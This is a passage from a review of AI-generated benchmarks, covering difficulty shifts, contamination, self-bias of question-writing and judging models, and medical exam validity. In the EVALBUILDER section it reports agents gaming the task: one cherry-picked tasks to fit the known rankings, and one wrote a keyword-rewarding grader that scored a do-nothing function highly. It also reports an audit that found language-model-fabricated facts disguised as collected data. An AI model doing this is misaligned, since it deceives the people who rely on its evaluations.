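The evidence from the other subjects applies only partly to a pericyclic test, because those subjects are all much broader. If a third of the questions in an organic chemistry test cover a different area of organic chemistry from the one the user had in mind, they are still on topic, but the same questions would be off-topic in a pericyclic test. Gu and colleagues could have tested SciCustom on a narrow topic by using one group of ChemBench questions, such as those on reaction mechanisms, as the expert test for comparison.

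The paper also gives no model scores on the pericyclic benchmark. It explains how to build the test, but without scores, readers cannot tell which model to use for these reactions or whether the test distinguishes between models.

A specialist could learn much more in a day or two. They could first answer the 100 questions without seeing the key and mark those that do not require knowledge of pericyclic reactions. Sorting the rest into the main classes, such as cycloadditions, ring closures and rearrangements, would show whether one class dominates. The specialist could then write 40 new questions. These would be too few to check the order of all ten models and would be better used to compare the top two or three, where a large gap in the same direction would at least support the choice of model.

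## Lost difficulty, leaked questions and changed rankings

When a language model writes questions to replace human-written ones, the new test may be easier or harder and may rank models differently. The published comparisons seem to conflict. One team reports that its generated questions were harder and left the ranking unchanged, while another found that its questions were easier and that one of its two rankings changed.

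### A perfect correlation between averages

Shashidhar and colleagues gave the YourBench software a few Wikipedia pages on each of seven subjects from the MMLU exam, including astronomy, anatomy and virology. The software wrote new multiple-choice questions for less than $15 in total. Eight models then answered both the new questions and the MMLU originals, and the researchers reported that the two sets ranked the models in the same order (a Spearman correlation of 1).

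That figure compares eight averages, one for each model across all seven subjects. When the researchers pooled the 56 separate scores (eight models in seven subjects), the correlation was only 0.30. Someone who wants to test only anatomy needs to know how well the two anatomy tests agree, which neither number measures. Within single subjects, the published scores give correlations of about 0.81 to 0.98.

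The pooled figure is low because it mixes differences between models with differences between subjects, as in this invented example:

| Subject | Model | Original test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | A | 55 | 85 |
| Anatomy | B | 50 | 80 |
| Astronomy | A | 90 | 65 |
| Astronomy | B | 85 | 60 |

Model A beats model B by five points every time, but the correlation across all four rows is −0.6 because anatomy became easier and astronomy harder. In the real subjects, too, difficulty shifted in different directions. The generated questions were harder overall, but in both virology and anatomy they were easier for seven of the eight models.

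Correlations of 0.81 to 0.98 are a good result, but the perfect correlation of 1 is partly luck. The models in second, third and fourth place averaged 83.4%, 80.3% and 77.6% on the original questions, and 69.9%, 69.6% and 69.3% on the generated ones. Even with 1,000 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of 1.4 points. If those three models were tied on the new test, they would still finish in the original order one time in six. The averages printed in the paper don't match its subject scores, and ranking the models by the printed averages would lower the correlation to 0.93.

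Harder questions are not necessarily better, because broken questions lower scores and make a test look difficult. In *BenchBench* (2026), language models designed tests for other models, and the designers that produced more broken questions tended to produce tests that separated strong models from weak ones less well (a correlation of about −0.62). The human check of YourBench covered questions from news, government and business documents but not the MMLU version, so it is unclear how much of that version's extra difficulty comes from broken questions.

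### Two reading tests rewritten by GPT-4-Turbo

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to recreate two reading tests that pair each question with a Wikipedia passage. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negation implies, and DROP tests whether it can count, compare and calculate with the numbers in a passage.

Both tests also include slightly edited versions of their items, to catch models that answer from superficial clues. One CondaQA passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly everything a man owned but spared his guitar and car. The question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. In the edited passage, the fire destroys the guitar too, so the correct answer changes.

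Getting acceptable questions from GPT-4-Turbo took many rounds of work. The instructions written for the original crowd workers made poor prompts. The researchers got better results by having the model write eight questions for each passage and keeping the first that passed a series of automatic filters. Even then, one of the researchers judged only 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid.

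Sixteen researchers in language technology then compared generated items with human-written ones. They often preferred the generated items, but only by a small margin. For CondaQA questions, the generated version won 11 of 31 comparisons, lost 10 and tied the rest. For DROP questions, it won 8 of 32 and lost 6. For edits that add a reasoning step to a DROP question, the human version won 11 to 6. The preference for generated items looks much stronger in a second analysis, but that analysis is biased in their favor because it includes only generated items that both the annotator and a team member considered valid, while keeping invalid human-written items.

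Before testing any models, the team removed the generated questions that it considered invalid, and those on which fewer than two of three crowd workers gave the same answer. The scores below are percentages of correct answers for CondaQA and word overlap with the correct answer (F1) for DROP:

| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, generated | DROP, original | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
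| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

All five models scored higher on the generated questions. On DROP, each gained 17 to 24 points, and their ranking stayed the same. On CondaQA, the gains ranged from 0.4 points for Llama to 14.3 for GPT-4o, which moved from last place to first. The Spearman correlation between the two CondaQA rankings is −0.30. A stricter CondaQA score gives credit only if a model answers a question correctly for the original passage and all three edited versions. On that score, Llama dropped from 51.2% to 36.4%, and from first place to last.

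Gill and colleagues conclude that a question can follow the instructions closely and still be easy. They think human writers interpret instructions more loosely and add variety that makes questions harder. The human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words, while the generated ones averaged 18. The team also suspects that its step-by-step prompts, which it needed to get valid questions, made the questions simpler.

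The loss of difficulty on DROP is probably much smaller than it appears in the table. The human-written questions in this comparison were unusually hard, for reasons the team could not identify. On 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, GPT-4o scored 83.1, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. The agreement filter may also have made the generated tests easier, since people disagree about difficult questions as well as ambiguous ones.

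The changed ranking on CondaQA is weak evidence too. The generated test had 59 questions, and its best and worst models were 7.8 points apart, or about five questions. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, that gap has a standard error of 5.8 points. A test this small cannot reliably separate its best model from its worst, so the ranking could have changed even if the generated questions measured the same skill as the originals.

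Much of the conflict with YourBench therefore comes from the size of the comparisons. Averaging over seven subjects evens out errors that show fully in a single test of 59 questions. The difference in tasks probably matters too. An anatomy question can be hard because few people know the fact, and a model writing questions can copy that fact from Wikipedia. A CondaQA question is hard because of how it relates to the wording of a passage, and a model that tends to write short, direct questions will often lose that difficulty.

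### Changing the retriever or the model

Many companies use retrieval systems to answer questions from their own documents. A retriever finds passages that resemble the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx tested whether such systems rank in the same order on generated questions as on human ones. They used four document collections, two public and two from the software company Pega, with about 100 human questions each. The Pega questions came from real users. GPT-4o wrote another 100 questions for each collection.

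The first experiment kept the language model fixed and varied the retriever, which returned one, five or ten passages, or ten with no minimum similarity to the question. The four settings ranked in mostly the same order on both sets of questions. Kendall's τ averaged 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and 0.67 with two other measures of similarity to the reference answer.

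The second experiment compared five language models using the same retriever. Here the rankings often disagreed, and some of the correlations were negative.

The first experiment succeeded partly because its task was easy. Four settings form only six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 means that one pair is reversed, and a random ranking would do at least that well one time in six. The settings also differed mainly in how much text they supplied, and more text usually helped on both sets of questions, a pattern that almost any reasonable test would have found.

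Van Elburg and colleagues attribute the disagreement in the second experiment to differences in style between the generated and human-written questions. The generated questions were simpler and more specific, such as which award an actor won at a particular film festival. A human-written question from the same collection asks how many state parks Virginia has, but the answer depends on the year (six in 1936 and 38 in 2016). Language models handle such vagueness differently, so the wording of the questions affects their ranking. When every system uses the same language model, the effect largely cancels out. The researchers also suspect that questions written by GPT-4o favoured GPT-4o.

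Even in the first experiment, the measure of whether the retriever puts useful passages at the top hardly agreed between generated and human questions, with an average τ of 0.08. Every setting did well on the generated questions, presumably because GPT-4o had written each one from a single document. Real questions often needed several passages, and the one-passage setting did clearly worse on most of the human sets. A company that relied on this measure and the generated questions could wrongly conclude that one passage is enough.

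The second experiment resembles the situation of someone choosing a model for a specialised field. It gives little support for using simple generated questions to make that choice, though its evidence is limited because it used only five models and no significance tests.

### Cheap substitutes and held-out models

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVALBUILDER*, gave AI agents the harder job of building a short test that ranks models much as a long, expensive one does. The expensive tests were SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems to fix, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. Five agents each built a substitute for both, with a target of 50 tasks and a limit of 16 hours.

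The agents could see how seven models had done on the expensive test and could try their own tasks on those models. The researchers held out three more models, so the agents had no access to them or their scores. Afterwards, the researchers collected new answers from all ten models.

The table gives the percentage of model pairs that each substitute ranked correctly, first for pairs of visible models and then for pairs with at least one held-out model. Spread is the standard deviation of the ten models' scores on the substitute, divided by the standard deviation of their scores on the expensive test.

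| Expensive test | Agent | Visible pairs | Pairs with a held-out model | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-5.2 | 38% | 58% | 0.26 |
| Terminal-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 58% | 0.88 |
| Terminal-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 33% | 0.12 |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 52% | 42% | 0.06 |
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% | 75% | 0.64 |
| SWE-bench | GLM-5.2 | 55% | 59% | 0.99 |
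| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 14% | 3.91 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55% | 32% | 0.43 |
| SWE-bench | GPT-5.4 | 55% | 68% | 0.20 |
| SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 68% | 0.27 |

Six of the ten substitutes compressed the differences between models by more than half. If two models are ten points apart on the expensive test, they would typically be two points apart on a substitute with a spread of 0.2, a difference of one task out of 50. But a wide spread doesn't guarantee quality. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench exaggerated the differences almost fourfold and put most of the pairs that included a held-out model in the wrong order.

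On average, the substitutes correctly ordered 56% of the visible pairs and 51% of the others, compared with 50% for random guessing. These are single runs with only ten models, so the differences between agents mean little. The overall result is still poor, especially since the agents knew the correct order of seven of the models.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's substitute for SWE-bench shows why held-out models matter. The agent wrote a large pool of tasks and found nine whose scores matched the known order of the visible models. That was too few to submit, so it added 31 tasks on which all the visible models scored the same. On the answers the agent had already collected, the resulting test ordered 90% of the visible pairs correctly. The final version ordered 55% correctly on new answers from the same models, and 32% of the pairs that included a held-out model.

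Choosing the best of many tests can be enough to produce a figure like 90% of model pairs ranked correctly. Seven models form 21 pairs, and a test that ranks the models at random will order at least 19 pairs correctly about once in 190 attempts. An agent that tried 100 such tests and kept the best would have a 42% chance of reaching 19, but that result would not help predict where an eighth model would rank.

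GPT-5.4 matched the known scores in another way, with a scoring program for the SWE-bench substitute that rewarded keywords and penalised long answers. When Zhu and colleagues tested the program on a function that did nothing, padded with the right keywords and irrelevant text, it gave a high score.

A benchmark's users are usually interested in models newer than the benchmark, so the held-out result is the one that applies to them. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested methods that use earlier models' results to shorten an existing benchmark. When the methods were trained on weaker models' results and then used to score the top 30% of models, all but one did worse than a random sample of questions.

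SciCustom is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't choose questions by how the ranked models answer them. Rerunning its published comparison with newer models would still be a useful check.

### When the source text is public

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) collects estimates of how common it is, including one that over 16% of MMLU was significantly contaminated for Llama 2. Restricting access to a test helps only partly, because its questions can still reach a model indirectly, for example when developers train the model on another model's output.

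A newly generated question cannot have been in earlier training data, but its source document may have been. If a model was trained on the furan paper, a test of whether it can work out which adduct forms is compromised, because the model could recall the paper's result instead. For a test of knowledge of Diels–Alder reactions, training on the paper is no more a leak than a chemist having read it.

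One way to look for memorised questions is to hide a wrong answer option and ask the model to supply it. A model that has never seen the question has little basis for guessing that exact option. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used this method on generated tests of machine learning and finance. Three models guessed the hidden option much less often on these tests than on existing public benchmarks. This is evidence that they had not memorised the questions, but the method cannot show whether they had memorised the source material.

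Another common method compares a model's scores on material from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A drop after the cutoff suggests that memory helped with the older material. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that the drop depends on who writes the questions. They had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months, each needing more than five steps of reasoning. Across eight models, scores averaged 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after the cutoff than on questions from earlier papers.

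The team also removed words from the abstracts of such papers and asked models to fill the gaps. Three older models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on abstracts published after their cutoffs. A similar drop on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, disappeared when a language model reworded the problems.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewriting changes the material so much that models no longer recognise it. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that remembering an abstract helps a lot with filling a gap in it and very little with a long calculation, whoever wrote the question. The evidence from newer models is also weak. Three of them lost only 0.7 to 2.3 points on the gap-filling task, which had 2,000 gaps. If half of the gaps came from after the cutoff, the standard error of such a difference would be at least 2.2 points.

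Memory cannot explain the 2.2-point rise on papers that a model has never seen, so the later questions were probably a little easier. A difference in difficulty of that size could hide a small benefit from memory. A generated test that shows no drop may therefore still be contaminated.

### Documents newer than the model

The most direct protection is to write questions from documents published after a model's training data ended. Shashidhar and colleagues released TEMPORA-0325 for this purpose. It contains 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025, so no model whose training data ended before that date could have been trained on them.

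Such a collection starts to go out of date as soon as developers train new models. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) listed the cutoffs of eight current models in October 2026. They ranged from September 2025 to June 2026, so all eight models could have trained on the documents in TEMPORA-0325. YourBench itself remains usable because users can give it newer documents.

BioStudyBench started from 404,019 records of biomedical papers that first appeared between July and September 2026, after all eight cutoffs. Automatic filters and scientific checks reduced these to 25 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a research question, finds and analyses the public data, and reports a result. A program then compares this result with the published one. The agent can search the literature, but its tools return only records dated before its cutoff.

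A model can often correctly answer a question about a paper that was not in its training data, because many studies confirm what people already expected. The researchers gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 of the new papers. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but among findings of a real effect, it got the direction and statistical significance right 83% of the time.

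Li and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol's predictions to screen out findings that were easy to guess, and they ran every model both with and without access to data. The models passed 24% to 51% of the tasks without data and 56% to 95% with it. The difference between a model's two pass rates is a much better measure of research ability than its pass rate with data. However, the screening favours results that GPT-6 Sol failed to predict, and surprising results are more likely to be wrong.

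Other projects add questions continually. *FinCutBench* (2026) has 200 finance questions for every month and tests each model on those from the months around its release date, to find when the model's knowledge ends. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tagging every task with its publication date, testing each model only on later tasks, and reporting results for a moving time window.

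Testing each model only on questions newer than its own cutoff makes models hard to compare. If one model's cutoff is January and another's is May, the first might face questions from February to June and the second only those from June. A difference in their scores could then come from the questions rather than from the models. Using only questions newer than the latest cutoff, as BioStudyBench does, solves this but leaves far fewer questions. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) contains 23,777 puzzles, of which 254 appeared on or after 1 May 2026, and only 56 of those were in the set used to test models. Three of the nine models had cutoffs in June, so even these puzzles may not have been new to every model. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, also had few questions recent enough for the newest models. Its builders plan a separate set drawn only from sources after the latest cutoff.

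Basing questions only on new research has the greatest drawbacks in narrow fields. Three months of biomedical research produced 25 usable tasks, and a chemist would find far fewer new papers on pericyclic reactions in that time. The orbital symmetry rules that predict the products of these reactions date from the 1960s, so a test restricted to new findings would also miss much of what the chemist needs a model to know. New papers would be more useful as a source of unfamiliar molecules for testing whether the model can apply the old rules.

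## Bias towards the models that wrote the questions

New source documents make it unlikely that a model has seen the answers before, but a model may still have an advantage on a test it wrote. It may know the chosen topics well and find the wording easy to follow. If it put a wrong answer in the key, it may repeat the mistake and get credit for it. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) call this advantage self-bias and measure it in seven models.

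### Measuring self-bias

A high score on its own test does not show that a model has an unfair advantage, because the model may be strong or the test easy. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide the model's score by the average score of a set of reference models on the same test. They do the same for a human-written test and subtract the second ratio from the first. Here is an invented example:

| Test | Model A | Reference average | Ratio |
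|---|---|---|---|
| Written by model A | 72% | 60% | 1.20 |
| Written by people | 55% | 50% | 1.10 |

Model A's self-bias is 1.20 − 1.10 = 0.10. If its relative lead had been the same as on the human-written test, it would have scored 66% on its own test, so the bias raised its score by six points.

Each of the seven models wrote a mathematics test and a test of language understanding. Yuan and colleagues compared these with the human-written benchmarks MATH and MMLU-Pro. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, these biases equal about 6 and 3.5 percentage points. Differences of that size could change the ranking of models of similar strength.

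Some models did better on the human-written benchmarks than on most of the generated tests, and a statistical check suggested that they had seen the benchmark questions in training. This lowers their own measured self-bias and raises that of the other models. It does not affect the two averages, because the seven models were also the reference models. Their ratios on any one test therefore average exactly 1, and the human-written benchmark cancels out.

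Differences in difficulty are harder to rule out. Suppose a strong model writes a hard test, on which it scores 60% and a weak model scores 30%. The weak model writes an easy test, on which the strong model scores 95% and the weak model scores 90%. Their ratios on their own tests are 1.33 and 0.97, so the average self-bias is 0.15 even if neither test favours its writer. If the stronger models among the seven wrote the harder tests, this effect could explain part of the 0.103.

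### Wrong keys, topics and style

Yuan and colleagues split self-bias into three parts by letting the model supply only one element of a test at a time. To isolate the effect of wrong answer keys, they had the model answer human-written questions and used its answers as the key. To isolate style, they had it reword human-written questions and kept the original keys. To isolate topics, they used the model's own questions but took the wording and keys from another source.

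| Part | Mathematics | Share of sum | Language understanding | Share of sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 0.0921 | 67% | 0.0545 | 80% |
| Choice of topics | 0.0247 | 18% | 0.0077 | 11% |
| Style | 0.0205 | 15% | 0.0061 | 9% |
| Sum | 0.1373 | | 0.0683 | |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.1032 | | 0.0575 | |

The parts add up to more than the measured self-bias, so they must overlap, and the percentages are shares of their sum.

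The topic figures are the least certain. Measuring them would have required people to reword and answer a large number of generated questions, but Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. If o3-mini makes some of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the questions, the topic figure includes part of the effect of wrong keys. The figures for wrong keys are sounder because they come from comparing the model's answers with the benchmarks' own keys. But they could be too high for real generated tests if a model makes more mistakes on other people's questions than on those it writes itself.

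Wrong answer keys favour the model that set them. Suppose models A and B each choose the correct option 70% of the time, independently on each attempt. When wrong, A always picks one distractor and B always picks a different one. If A sets the key and later answers the question again, its two answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. B's answer matches A's key with probability 0.7² = 0.49. A therefore leads by nine percentage points on a test with its own keys, although the two models are equally good.

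Yuan and colleagues prove a general version. Let *p*ᵢ(*y*) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y*, and let there be *T* models. On average, a model agrees with its own key more often than with the key of a model drawn at random from the group, by

(1/2*T*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (*p*ᵢ(*y*) − *p*ⱼ(*y*))².

This is zero only if all the models answer alike, in which case they also make the same mistakes.

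### Pooling several writers

As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues propose having several models write questions and correct one another's work. Each model lists the ways in which questions could vary, such as topic or number of reasoning steps, and then merges all the lists before writing. A randomly chosen model rewords each question. All the models answer it, and the model that first wrote it sets the final answer key after reading their answers and reasoning.

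The program then mixes the writers' questions into one test. It starts by giving each writer an equal share and calculates each model's average score over all the writers' tests. A writer whose test gives scores that correlate well with these averages gets a larger share. If three writers' correlations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, they supply 45, 40 and 15 of 100 questions. The new shares change the average scores, so the program repeats the calculation until the shares stop changing.

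These are the results for one of the two generation methods that Yuan and colleagues tried, with the Pearson correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests:

| Version | Mathematics: self-bias | Correlation | Language understanding: self-bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| Topics, wording and keys corrected | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
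| Writers mixed equally | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| Writers weighted | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Over both methods and a third subject, commonsense reasoning, the average correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The procedure used about 30% more tokens.

Most of the improvement came from mixing. In mathematics, the corrections lowered self-bias by 0.020, and equal mixing lowered it by another 0.078. Correcting the keys had surprisingly little effect, given that it targeted the largest source of bias. The share of correct keys, as judged by o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so about one in nine was still wrong.

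Mixing questions from several models reduces self-bias mainly by dilution. With seven writers, each model wrote only about a seventh of the test, and every other writer has a similar advantage on its own share. Self-bias in equal mixes fell from 0.031 with three writers to 0.008 with seven. A model that wrote no questions remains at a slight disadvantage to all the writers. The weighting hardly matters in small groups. With three writers, it raised the correlation with the human-written test only from 0.909 to 0.912.

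Mixing questions from several models does not remove an error that all of these models share, and neither does voting on answer keys. With such an error, measured self-bias could be close to zero because none of these models gains an advantage over the others, even though a better model loses points for answering correctly.

The weighting can make this problem worse, because it treats the pooled result as a substitute for a human-written test. If six writers share a mistake and the seventh does not, the seventh's test will tend to agree less with the pool and will supply fewer questions. The higher correlations with MATH and MMLU-Pro suggest that shared errors were not a dominant problem in those subjects. Shared errors could be more common in a narrow field, where there would be no human-written test to reveal them. A specialist should check some of the answer keys that all the writers agree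 on, as well as the disputed ones.

### When the writer also scores the answers

Multiple-choice tests need no judge, but open-ended ones often use a language model to score the answers, and it may be the model that wrote the questions. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, a study from Google and ETH Zurich, tested this combination on translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the text scored the translations. These are the average ranks, where lower is better:

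| Translator | Test by Gemini | Test by GPT-4.1 | Test by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Each model ranked itself first. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means that the model favours itself. For Claude, self-bias is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55. The size of this number is not comparable with Yuan and colleagues' ratios, which are on a different scale.

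To separate the two roles, Xu and colleagues used an unrelated program to score translations of the models' texts, and used the models to judge translations of human-written texts.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Scoring only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases compound, because all three models favoured themselves more when they both wrote the texts and scored than when they only wrote the texts. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves even more when they only scored. The scoring-only condition used different texts, so Xu and colleagues warn against comparing it directly. On these figures, scoring seems to be the larger problem, and only Claude's results clearly fit the conclusion that the biases compound.

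The bias from writing also depended on the language. When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, the bias was close to zero for all three (0.02, 0.05 and −0.08). When Gemini wrote in Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of its texts broke down into repeated phrases, and it was better than the other models at turning such texts back into normal English. Choosing more varied texts brought GPT-4.1's writing bias closer to zero, from −0.296 on its 50 most repetitive texts to −0.195 on its 50 most varied.

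Language models write fluent English, so style should give them little advantage on ordinary science questions. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that style accounts for a small share of the bias. Questions written in an unusual chemical notation might be closer to the Bemba case.

Self-bias mattered much less when differences in quality were large. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude all ranked three weaker open models in the same order.

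### Answers taken from a source

If wrong answer keys cause most self-bias, a test whose answers come from a corpus or an ontology should have much less of it. In Yuan and colleagues' figures, topics and style together account for a self-bias of 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. With a reference average of 60%, that would leave an advantage of about three percentage points and one percentage point, respectively.

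Protection against this bias should be strongest for questions derived from an ontology, where a program sets the answer key and a model usually only improves the wording. *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand body movements in first-person video, relies on the same argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash fills in fixed question templates, and set rules derive the answers and distractors from annotations. This is a good reason to expect little bias, but it doesn't show how much there is.

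When a test selects its questions from existing datasets, its answer keys are only as independent of the tested models as those datasets are. Some of SciCustom's source datasets contain answers written by GPT models. A model can also influence such a test by choosing the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 does this in SciCustom and is also one of the models ranked, but it has no control over the answer keys.

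Questions written from papers are more exposed to this bias. A model that misreads a passage when writing a question can make the same mistake when it takes the test. In the furan example, a model that confuses the more abundant product with the faster-forming one could write a wrong answer key and later be marked correct for giving the same answer.

The source also has to be genuine. *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) contains 3,266 questions about wine, built from facts in government registries, journals, Wikipedia and Wikidata. Its main claimed advantage is that no language model supplied the answers. However, an audit found that 19 of the 35 programs meant to collect the facts contained facts made up by a language model and disguised as collected data. Khudov rebuilt all 19 before the release. Without the audit, some of the test's answers would have come from a model.

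### What the measurements show

A model may score higher on its own questions because they are easier, so a test for self-bias has to compare it with other models on those questions. It also has to compare them on questions the model didn't write, because the model may be better overall. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), which has models write reasoning tests, makes only the first comparison. Claude models led the others by 2.00 on Claude's test, while GPT and Gemini models trailed by 0.53 and 0.24 on theirs. The paper concludes that there is no family advantage, but a weak family could also score level with the others if it had a large unfair advantage on its own test.

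Gill and colleagues' reading tests allow a rough check with both comparisons because they include human-written originals. GPT-4-Turbo had a self-bias of −0.05 on its version of CondaQA and 0.03 on its version of DROP, using Yuan and colleagues' formula with the five tested models as the reference group. It had no clear advantage on either, as expected from the argument about keys, since crowd workers had checked the answers. However, the CondaQA test had only 59 questions.

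OenoBench gives the strongest evidence that sourcing the answers is not enough to prevent this bias. Five model families wrote most of its questions, each from a collected fact. The three Claude configurations scored 9.1 to 10.0 points higher on Claude's questions than on other models' questions. For OpenAI's models, the difference between their own family's questions and the rest was less than two points in either direction, and Google's models scored 6.1 to 10.4 points lower on Gemini's questions.

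Those gaps are not adjusted for difficulty, and Khudov reports that Gemini's questions were harder for every model. Calculating the gaps separately for each of the benchmark's four difficulty levels, then averaging them weighted by number of questions, reduces Claude's advantage to between six and seven points and Google's disadvantage to between two and five. Claude's advantage therefore looks real, especially as Khudov found that Claude's questions were easier only for Claude models. Khudov attributes the advantage to style. Another possibility is that Claude finds it easy to reject distractors it wrote. Because Claude wrote only 19% of the questions, even a nine-point advantage on them adds less than two points to its total.

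*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), a study of question answering for retailers, handled difficulty better. Three models wrote 560 questions each, and a regression adjusted for the difficulty of each set and the strength of each model. Google's Gemma 4 scored 5.7 points higher on Gemini's questions than on the other two sets, but the average model also scored 2.7 points higher on them, which leaves only 3.0 points that could come from the family connection. The regression showed no significant advantage for any family, and the models ranked almost identically on all three sets. However, retail questions are very different from chemistry questions, and the models' scores were so far apart that a small bias could hardly have changed their order.

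For two tests in technical fields, researchers changed the question writer but kept the source material the same. In *EpiQAL*, Wei, Min and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen model to write epidemiology questions from research articles, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write new ones from 50 articles for each of three question types. The rankings of 13 models on the two versions correlated at 0.86, 0.81 and 0.74 for the three types. Without the three Qwen models, the correlations were 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00.

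Wei and colleagues correctly infer that the agreement does not depend on Qwen models doing well on Qwen's questions. But the last figure also means that the ten other models kept exactly the same order, so every change in that ranking involved a Qwen model. Self-bias could explain these changes if the Qwen models ranked higher on Qwen's questions, but the correlations do not show which way they moved. Wei and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

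For *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a test of industrial knowledge, Qwen-Plus wrote the original questions and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 300 new ones from 100 of the same texts. GPT-6 Sol, which belongs to neither family, scored 89.0% on Qwen's questions from those texts and 84.3% on Claude's. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.0 to 10.3 points. The uncertainty for a single model is nearly six points either way, so a comparison with 300 questions could easily fail to detect the advantage of one to three points that the model that wrote the questions might still have from their topics and style.

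Self-bias can leave the rest of a ranking almost unchanged. *RankJudge* (2026) compares 21 models as judges of conversations that another model generates. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the generator, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 models stayed in almost the same order. Imran and Solanky, who used a single model to write ResearchQA, recommend using several model families in future. For an existing test, an easier precaution is to exclude the model that wrote the questions and its close relatives from the ranking, or to rank them only on questions that other models wrote.

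## Whether expert-curated benchmarks measure the right skill

If an expert-curated benchmark measures the wrong skill, a generated test that agrees with it probably does too. Even a good expert test offers limited reassurance, because correlations do not carry over from one pair of measures to the next. Suppose a generated medical test correlates with an exam at *a*, and the exam correlates with clinical performance at *b*. The correlation between the generated test and clinical performance can then lie anywhere in the range

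*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If *a* and *b* are both 0.7, the range runs from −0.02 to 1. Raising *a* to 0.9 narrows it to between 0.32 and 0.94.

### Medical exams and real patients

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam built for people may not support the same conclusions about a model. Researchers have compared doctors' licensing scores with their later professional success, but hardly anyone has done the equivalent for language models. Yet 60% of the studies in the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models relied on public benchmarks built from exams.

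Alaa and colleagues tried such a check on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. They converted each correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, into a standard medical code, then searched a large hospital's records for ten notes in which a doctor had written that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". The models had answer options for the exam questions but not for the real cases.

All figures below are percentages of correct answers. The first three columns of figures come from the paper, and the last is calculated from them, assuming that every question had its ten cases.

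| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, exam question right | Real cases, exam question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

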